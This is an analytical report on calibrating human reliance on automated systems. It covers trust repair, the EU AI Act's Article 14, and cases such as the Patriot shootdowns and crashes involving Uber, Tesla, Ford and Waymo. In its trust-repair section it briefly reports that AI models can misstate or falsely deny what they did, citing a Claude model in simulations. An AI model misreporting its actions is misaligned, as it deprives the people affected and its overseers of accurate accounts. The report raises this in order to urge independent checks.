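Designers can reply that doing nothing also causes harm, because if people abandon a good guide robot after one rare error, some may later die in an exit that the robot would have steered them away from. That risk justifies raising trust to the level that the robot's accuracy warrants, but no further. Beltrão and colleagues make a similar point about technology in general, arguing that designers should aim for an appropriate level of trust, not the highest one.

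An honest attempt to repair trust gives people evidence they can use. "The left camera was dirty, a technician has cleaned it, and the robot has since passed 50 test runs" is a reason to rely on the robot more, but an apology such as "I'm sorry, I'll do better" is no reason to do so unless someone has changed the machine. Sometimes the message after an error should lower trust, for example when engineers discover that the fault affects every robot of that model.

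The problem may be worse with robots run by AI models, which can compose a convincing apology or explanation for each listener. These models can also be wrong about what they did, or falsely deny it, as a Claude model did in Anthropic's simulations. An organisation should therefore check a robot's account of its errors against independent logs before the robot explains them to the people affected.

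An evaluator can test whether a trust-repair message misleads people by using the same message for two robots, one with the fault fixed and one without. If reliance recovers equally on both, the message is restoring reliance without helping people tell whether the fault was fixed.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act explicitly names automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. The article requires providers (the companies that develop AI systems) to design systems the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use.

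The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to enable the people who oversee a system to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware that they may rely on its output automatically or too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override its output
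- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, at least two competent people must also confirm the identification separately before anyone acts on it. Exceptions are possible for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

The Act requires providers to make awareness of automation bias possible, but does not expressly require them to reduce the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat this as a duty to issue a notice. That might achieve little: in the spacecraft experiment, 80 per cent of the students who had received only a warning missed the first silent failure. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that courts should read the article as requiring measures that work, because it requires oversight to be effective.

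Another difficulty is that Article 14 places the duty on providers, while the organisation using the system controls workload, staffing and training, which also affect automation bias. Article 26 requires that organisation to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but it does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think it plausible to infer that the organisation must also make its staff aware of the bias.

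Enforcement will be hard because a single bad decision rarely proves that someone deferred to a machine. Investigators would usually need to examine many decisions, or have an expert review working conditions and records. For example, time stamps might show that an operator approved each recommendation too quickly to have read it.

The article also doesn't mention the opposite error. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that providers may encourage people to overrule AI too often, which could harm the people affected by the decisions. However, the requirement that overseers understand the system's capacities as well as its limitations partly supports calibration in both directions.

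As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet apply. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed it. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms the new dates:

| Kind of high-risk system | When the rules apply |
|---|---|
| Sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as dispatching emergency services | 2 December 2027 |
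| AI in regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Article 14 won't apply directly to many robots, because the 2026 regulation moved machinery, a category that can include robots, out of the group of products that the article covers directly. The Commission must instead add requirements that reflect those of the AI Act to the EU's separate machinery rules, and these requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. The AI Act doesn't cover systems used exclusively for military purposes, so an armed robot like SWORDS would fall outside it.

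Systems on the market before these dates generally have to comply only if their design later changes significantly. However, providers and users of such systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. A public fire service could therefore lawfully use an older high-risk system for several more years without meeting Article 14, so it has reason to test for overreliance now.

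### Matching the remedy to the fault

An evaluator can use the pattern of errors to choose which remedy to try first. The table applies once the evaluator has worked out how much reliance is warranted and ruled out the simpler fix of repairing the machine.

| Observed pattern | Remedy to try first | What to check in the retest |
|---|---|---|
| People switch equally often to right and wrong advice | Show accurate confidence for each case | Whether they now switch more often to right advice than to wrong |
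| They accept advice at once, without checking | Ask for their own decision first | Whether they still accept good advice, and how long they take |
| They miss dangers when the system is silent | Include silent failures in training | Whether they notice new ones, and whether other tasks suffer |
| They overrely only when conditions change | Prompt them when reliance looks wrong | What share of prompts is justified, and how many people ignore |
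| They reject a system more accurate than they are | Show its record by condition, or allow limited adjustments | Whether their final answers improve |
| They abandon it after an error that engineers have fixed | Explain the cause and the repair when they next have to choose | Whether reliance stays low on a robot with the fault unfixed |
| They follow it despite rating it poorly | Provide an alternative and make refusal easy | Whether they still follow it when they think the study is over |

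The last pattern may have nothing to do with trust. If volunteers follow a robot to please the experimenter, or workers follow it because a manager expects them to, a confidence display will probably change little. Workers may need a written rule that protects them from punishment for overruling the robot in good faith.

A retest should use new cases and include a comparison group that receives no remedy. Investigators usually intervene when reliance looks unusually bad, and some of those extreme results will move back towards the average without a remedy.

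The retest also needs to include enough errors by the system. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 60 to 40 per cent in the share of wrong advice that people accept, an evaluator needs about 97 independent cases of wrong advice in each group. If the system is wrong one time in ten, that takes about 970 cases per group. Evaluators can plant extra errors to save time, but a system that errs more often also warrants less reliance. If they plant many, people who become more sceptical during the retest may be responding correctly to the test and could then rely too little on the real system.

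## Checking reliance once the system is in use

People's reliance on a system can change after laboratory testing ends. Experiments usually last an hour or two and include many system errors so that researchers can study how people respond to them. In the drone data that Guo and Yang used, the detection system was wrong in 10 to 30 per cent of trials. Most organisations would want a system for dangerous work to fail far less often, perhaps once in several thousand uses, and their staff might use it for years.

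Under Guo and Yang's trust model, the trust of the person in the earlier example would rise from 0.80 to 0.998 after 1,000 successes. The first failure would lower it only to 0.995, so the person would hardly become more careful. This extrapolates well beyond the 100 trials in their data.

Employers also set rules and staffing levels that few experiments reproduce.

### What an organisation can record

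Many automated systems already keep logs that can help an organisation monitor reliance, but each kind of record can mislead.

| Record | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | How often people reject the system's output | A low rate could mean a good system or inattentive staff |
| Time to accept | Whether people had time to check | A long delay could mean an interruption |
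| Takeovers | When people step in | Some takeovers are routine, such as leaving a motorway |
| Near misses | Failures that did no harm | People report only those they notice and are willing to admit |
| Cases with known answers | How many errors people catch | People may be more careful if they recognise a test |

Suppose operators receive 1,000 recommendations and override 50, and reviewers find that 30 of those overrides were correct. To learn how many errors the operators missed, the reviewers also need to check some of the 950 accepted recommendations. If they check 100 at random and find two wrong, there are probably about 19 wrong ones among the 950. The operators therefore caught 30 of about 49 errors, or 61 per cent. This estimate is imprecise because the sample contained only two errors, and its 95 per cent interval runs from about 31 to 93 per cent.

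Planted cases can give a more precise answer. A hospital could take old scans with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses, attach wrong AI readings to some, and mix them into radiologists' normal work. If the radiologists caught 27 of 30 planted errors, the 95 per cent confidence interval for their detection rate would run from about 73 to 98 per cent. The hospital would have to make sure that no planted reading could affect a patient's treatment. Tests of weapons crews and drivers would need to take place in a simulator or on a closed track.

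### Fighter pilots and the system that takes over

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) takes control of an F-16 that is about to hit the ground and flies it upwards. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) reports interviews with F-16 pilots from the first year of a field study.

Earlier interviews with the system's test pilots found that their trust depended partly on engineers eliminating nuisance activations, in which the system takes over when there is no danger. It also depended on the escape manoeuvre resembling one the pilots would have flown themselves, and on training that demonstrated the system's reliability. The result for nuisance activations supports the laboratory finding that false alarms damage trust. The interviews can't show how large the effect is, because no comparison group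 flew with a version that often activated needlessly.

Reports of lives saved may also affect trust. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems* mentions press coverage of the first F-16 the system was credited with saving, in Syria, and notes that the researchers hoped to see more such articles as they worked to improve trust. In May 2016, the system kept an aircraft from hitting the ground after a pilot training with the Arizona Air National Guard lost consciousness. By the time the Air Force declassified the cockpit video, it credited the system with saving four lives, according to AOPA's *Automation saves another pilot*.

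Such saves leave unusually good evidence of successful reliance. It is often hard to show that an accident would have happened without the system, but here the recording shows an aircraft heading for the ground with nobody flying it. Most pilots will never experience a save, so their trust has to rest largely on training and on what they hear. This fits the earlier finding that hearsay can change how people respond to alarms.

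Publicity about saves can also distort trust, because news reports rarely mention unnecessary activations. Four saved lives are a strong reason to leave the system on, but pilots also need to know how often it takes over unnecessarily. An air force could publish both figures for each type of mission.

Some aviation specialists think distrust is the greater danger. *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a presentation on air safety, argues that in many cases "human distrust of automation is the killer". Its two examples are the Air Force's long delay in introducing Auto-GCAS and the 2015 crash of a US Army Black Hawk helicopter in the Gulf of Mexico, which killed seven Marines and four members of the Louisiana National Guard. The crew became disoriented in fog and darkness soon after take-off. They set up the automatic hover but engaged it far too late.

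Relying on the automation sooner might have saved the crew, so this was probably underreliance, but it is weaker evidence of distrust. Nobody could ask the crew afterwards whether they trusted the automatic hover. They may have trusted it but been too disoriented or busy to engage it, like the operators in Lee and See's review who intended to use automation but had no time to switch it on.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

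During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three people. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, attributed the incidents to a complex chain of failures. The electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft performed very poorly, and Patriot batteries received little information from other air defences. The batteries also worked largely automatically, and the Army had trained their operators to trust the software. The board added that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes.

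Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and the board judged eight of those engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties over the same period, so Patriot shot down a friendly aircraft about once in every 20,000 sorties. However, friendly aircraft accounted for two of its 11 engagements, or 18 per cent.

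Both figures are correct, but they could lead a crew to opposite conclusions. A crew that had watched thousands of friendly aircraft pass safely could reasonably think the system almost infallible. Yet judging by these few engagements, when the system classified something as an enemy missile, the chance of a mistake was nearly one in five. As with the fire alarm, danger was so rare that even a tiny false alarm rate made a large share of the alarms false. But rejecting every engagement would have let all nine missiles through.

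*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) blames the Army's "naïve" trust in the system. Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, had warned about its automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper. Hawley argues that success in the 1991 Gulf War made the Army complacent, and that it then reduced crews' experience and training and relied on rote drills for the training it kept. Hawley has an interest in an explanation that vindicates those warnings, but the Army's board of inquiry also criticised the drills.

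This account supports the finding from the simulated spacecraft experiment that people who had trained with a faultless aid often missed its first failure. It fits less well with the idea that reliance comes mainly from an operator's own attitude. Hawley argues that the Army had trained the crews to act as they did and that commanders encouraged it. A questionnaire measuring each operator's trust could have missed the main cause of the crews' reliance.

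The loss of the F-18 also involved more than overtrust, because a safeguard added after the Tornado incident made a new error possible. Commanders wanted a second look before the system fired, so they had crews keep the launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. When radar interference produced a false missile track, an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. In automatic mode, that order was enough for the system to fire, which the officer either did not know or forgot under pressure.

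The Air Force then stopped Patriot units from firing without its specific permission. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to get permission, so the decision effectively took Patriot out of the war. This did no harm because no more missiles came. If they had, underreliance might have killed people. As with the armed robot that stayed behind sandbags in Iraq, commanders decided how far everyone below them could rely on the machine.

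Army researchers who investigated the incidents recommended giving operators more effective control and re-examining how much expertise they needed, according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*. The Army has since taught trainees to question the system's classifications. But Hawley reports that similar mistakes still occurred in later tests of software upgrades, particularly when events didn't follow the script. Those tests are useful for monitoring because they show whether the new training works on unfamiliar failures.

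Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* uses the Tornado incident to argue that it is hard to strike the right balance between human and machine decisions. The same problem arises when AI software proposes targets and officers approve them. Suppose a log shows that an officer approved a target after 20 seconds, although the required checks take at least five minutes. The officer did not complete the checks in that time, but someone may have checked the target earlier, and the target may have been correct. To find out, an investigator would need the records of earlier checks and an independent review of both approved and rejected targets.

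### The test driver in Tempe

In March 2018, an automated Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the vehicle detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her correctly. Uber had disabled the car's original emergency braking and relied on the operator in the driver's seat to step in.

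The operator was streaming a video on a phone throughout the trip and looked down for nearly a third of the trip. Investigators calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start responding in time to prevent the crash.

The NTSB described this prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a system less carefully when it seldom fails. Uber's test vehicles had driven the route about 50,000 times. The NTSB's finding is consistent with laboratory evidence that people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare. The operator had received training and knew how the system worked, which suggests that knowledge of a system is not enough to prevent overreliance.

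One crash can't show how much of the distraction the automation caused, since people also use phones in ordinary cars. Uber had cameras facing its operators, so before the crash it could have compared how often they looked away with the automation on and off. But supervisors told investigators they rarely reviewed the videos.

Even a very small sample would have revealed the problem. If an operator looks down for a third of a trip, at least one of ten well-spaced, randomly chosen frames will show it about 98 per cent of the time. About five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the number of operators per vehicle from two to one, which removed a colleague who might have noticed.

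When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second person back in each vehicle. It also installed cameras that alerted the operator and sent a report to a supervisor when the operator looked away for several seconds.

### Drivers who supervise their own cars

Many drivers now do a similar job without professional training or a supervisor. Partial automation steers a car and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment.

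In *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research organisation funded by insurers, describes two studies published in 2024 that followed drivers of partially automated cars for a month. In the first, three groups drove Volvos with partial automation. One group was distracted for more than 30 per cent of the time it used the system, and this did not improve over the month. Ian Reagan, one of the researchers, concluded that the technology was linked to more distraction in all three groups.

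Drivers may turn automation on when they already want to do something else, so the link between automation and distraction does not prove that one causes the other. AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Prevalence of Drowsy & Distracted Driving While Using Partial Driving Automation* (2025) describes a study designed to examine this possibility. The study uses recordings of more than 230 drivers, each observed for up to 18 months, to compare periods when the automation was on with periods when it was available but off.

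The second study followed 14 people as they drove a Tesla with Autopilot. None had used partial automation before. Malay Mail (2024) reported that the drivers covered more than 19,300 kilometres and triggered 3,858 attention warnings, or about one every five kilometres. They responded in about three seconds on average, usually by nudging the steering wheel.

A quick response to these warnings is weak evidence of attention, since a driver can nudge the wheel without looking up. Even if the driver responds within three seconds, a car at 110 kilometres an hour can travel about 90 metres in that time. A manufacturer that monitored only response times could mistake drivers' growing skill at silencing the warnings for safer driving.

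Ford's BlueCruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on some roads, used a camera to check where they were looking. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) examines two crashes from early 2024 in which Fords using the system hit stationary vehicles at night at more than 70 miles an hour, killing three people. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered before impact, although in both cases the vehicle ahead had just swerved around the stationary one.

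In the San Antonio crash, the driver had repeatedly looked away, probably at the navigation display. Brief glances at the road reset the timer for the distraction alert, so the system did not detect how little attention the driver was paying overall. In the Philadelphia crash, the driver was probably using a phone. The NTSB found that the camera could not distinguish looking at the road from looking at an object held in front of it.

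The agency cited overreliance in both cases. The evidence is clearer for San Antonio, where the agency ruled out that the Ford driver was intoxicated. The Philadelphia driver was impaired by alcohol, and cannabis may have made the impairment worse. That driver was also going about 27 miles an hour over the limit, and nobody can say whether they would have stopped in time without the automation.

Drivers may also have had reason to overestimate what these cars could do. According to the owner's manual, the collision warning and emergency braking could detect stationary vehicles and worked up to the car's top speed, though emergency braking could be less effective at night. Yet Ford told investigators it did not expect current systems of this kind to recognise a stationary vehicle as a hazard at highway speed at night.

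Small design choices may affect how willing drivers are to step in. Some systems switch off when the driver steers, while others let the driver and the automation steer together. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) reports that drivers accustomed to systems that switch off were less willing to steer or put their hands on the wheel in difficult situations than drivers accustomed to shared steering. This supports the idea that people are more willing to intervene when it takes little effort. But the study did not randomly assign drivers to cars, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

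It is also doubtful that partial automation makes driving safer overall. The NTSB cites an IIHS analysis that found cars with partial automation did not have a lower crash rate than similar cars with only crash-avoidance features. The cars dated from 2013 to 2019, so newer systems may do better. But the comparison includes the many journeys that ended safely, which crash investigations leave out.

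### What crash records leave out

US manufacturers must report certain crashes if partial automation was on within 30 seconds of impact, but they don't always find out about these crashes promptly, or at all. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash nearly two weeks later from an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash about a month later, when investigators asked about it. The NTSB concluded that the federal database probably misses some crashes. Manufacturers also learn of crashes in different ways, so a company whose cars send crash data automatically could appear to have a worse safety record than one that hears of only a few crashes.

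Even when a crash is on record, the public may not learn why it happened. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports that two Teslas were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance on, and that Tesla had redacted the reasons from the federal records. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes similar difficulties with redacted records. "Engaged" means only that the system was on, not that it caused the crash or that the driver relied on it too much.

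Early accounts can be wrong too. In June 2026 a Tesla hit a house in Texas and killed a woman inside. TechSpot's *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home* (2026) reported that the driver told sheriff's deputies an automated driving system was in use. Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026) reported that federal investigators later found the driver had pressed the accelerator to full speed, which suggests that the software was not to blame.

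A driver can also make the opposite mistake and rely on automation that is switched off. Kyle Shanahan, head coach of the San Francisco 49ers football team, told reporters in August 2026 that he had crashed into oncoming traffic after bending down to pick up a phone. Carscoops' *Self-Driving Tech Was Supposed To Be Safer* reports that Shanahan had wrongly assumed the Tesla's automation was on. This was overreliance, but such a crash doesn't have to be reported as an automation crash unless the system was on in the 30 seconds before it.

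The largest gap in crash records is that they leave out trips without a crash. If drivers were distracted 30 per cent of the time and distraction had no effect on safety, investigators would still find it in about 30 per cent of crashes, and in both of two randomly chosen crashes about 9 per cent of the time. Counting distracted drivers in crash reports therefore can't show how dangerous distraction is. The NTSB's reconstructions are better evidence because they estimate what an attentive driver could have done, but they can't show how often other drivers looked away and came to no harm.

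The NTSB wants new cars with partial automation to record when the system is available and engaged, when it will not engage, what alerts it gives and what faults occur. To calculate risk, researchers would also need to know how far people drive with the system on and off, and on what kinds of road.

### Passengers who cannot take over

A passenger in a driverless taxi decides whether to rely on the car when getting in. After that, looking at a phone is harmless because the passenger has no driving to do. Doing the same is overreliance for the driver of a partly automated car, who must keep judging when to intervene. Evidence that drivers supervise badly is therefore no reason to avoid a car that doesn't need their supervision.

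The main concern with driverless cars may be underreliance. *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* (Slotkin, 2026) argues that people reject the cars because they compare them with an idealised version of their own driving. Slotkin, a neurosurgeon, cites figures from the driverless taxi company Waymo showing that, over more than 220 million miles, its vehicles had 94 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers on the same roads. These are the company's own figures, but Slotkin notes that peer-reviewed analyses have reached similar conclusions.

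If the figure is right, a driver would have to be about 17 times (1/0.06) safer than average on those roads to match Waymo. Sober, careful drivers are safer than average, because the average includes people who are drunk or speeding, but few could be that much safer. Refusing a Waymo ride for fear of a crash and driving instead would therefore usually be underreliance. The figure does not apply to other companies' cars or to places where Waymo has not operated.

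Slotkin's explanation fits the experiments in which people who were confident in their own skill used automation less, but the essay does not test it. Low use also would not prove distrust, since people may find another taxi cheaper or quicker.

Visible failures may also matter more to the public than the overall record. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, some Waymo cars stopped at dark traffic lights while they waited for remote staff to confirm what to do. Videos spread online, and a city supervisor called for a hearing. Waymo later reported that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that night without a crash. Human drivers could easily get past the same lights, so the reaction resembles results from experiments in which people lost more trust in an aid when it failed at something they found easy. The stoppages also revealed a real weakness, because blocked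 roads can delay ambulances even if nobody crashes.

A single collision is also poor evidence of how much people should rely on these cars. In January 2026, a driverless Waymo struck a student in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. The NTSB opened an investigation but had not determined the cause when it published its initial account.

A taxi company that runs both driverless and human-driven cars could measure underreliance directly by offering some customers a choice between the two, at the same price and with the same wait, and recording which they pick. It could also show a randomly chosen half of these customers the safety record for that area before they choose, to find out whether accurate information changes their decision.
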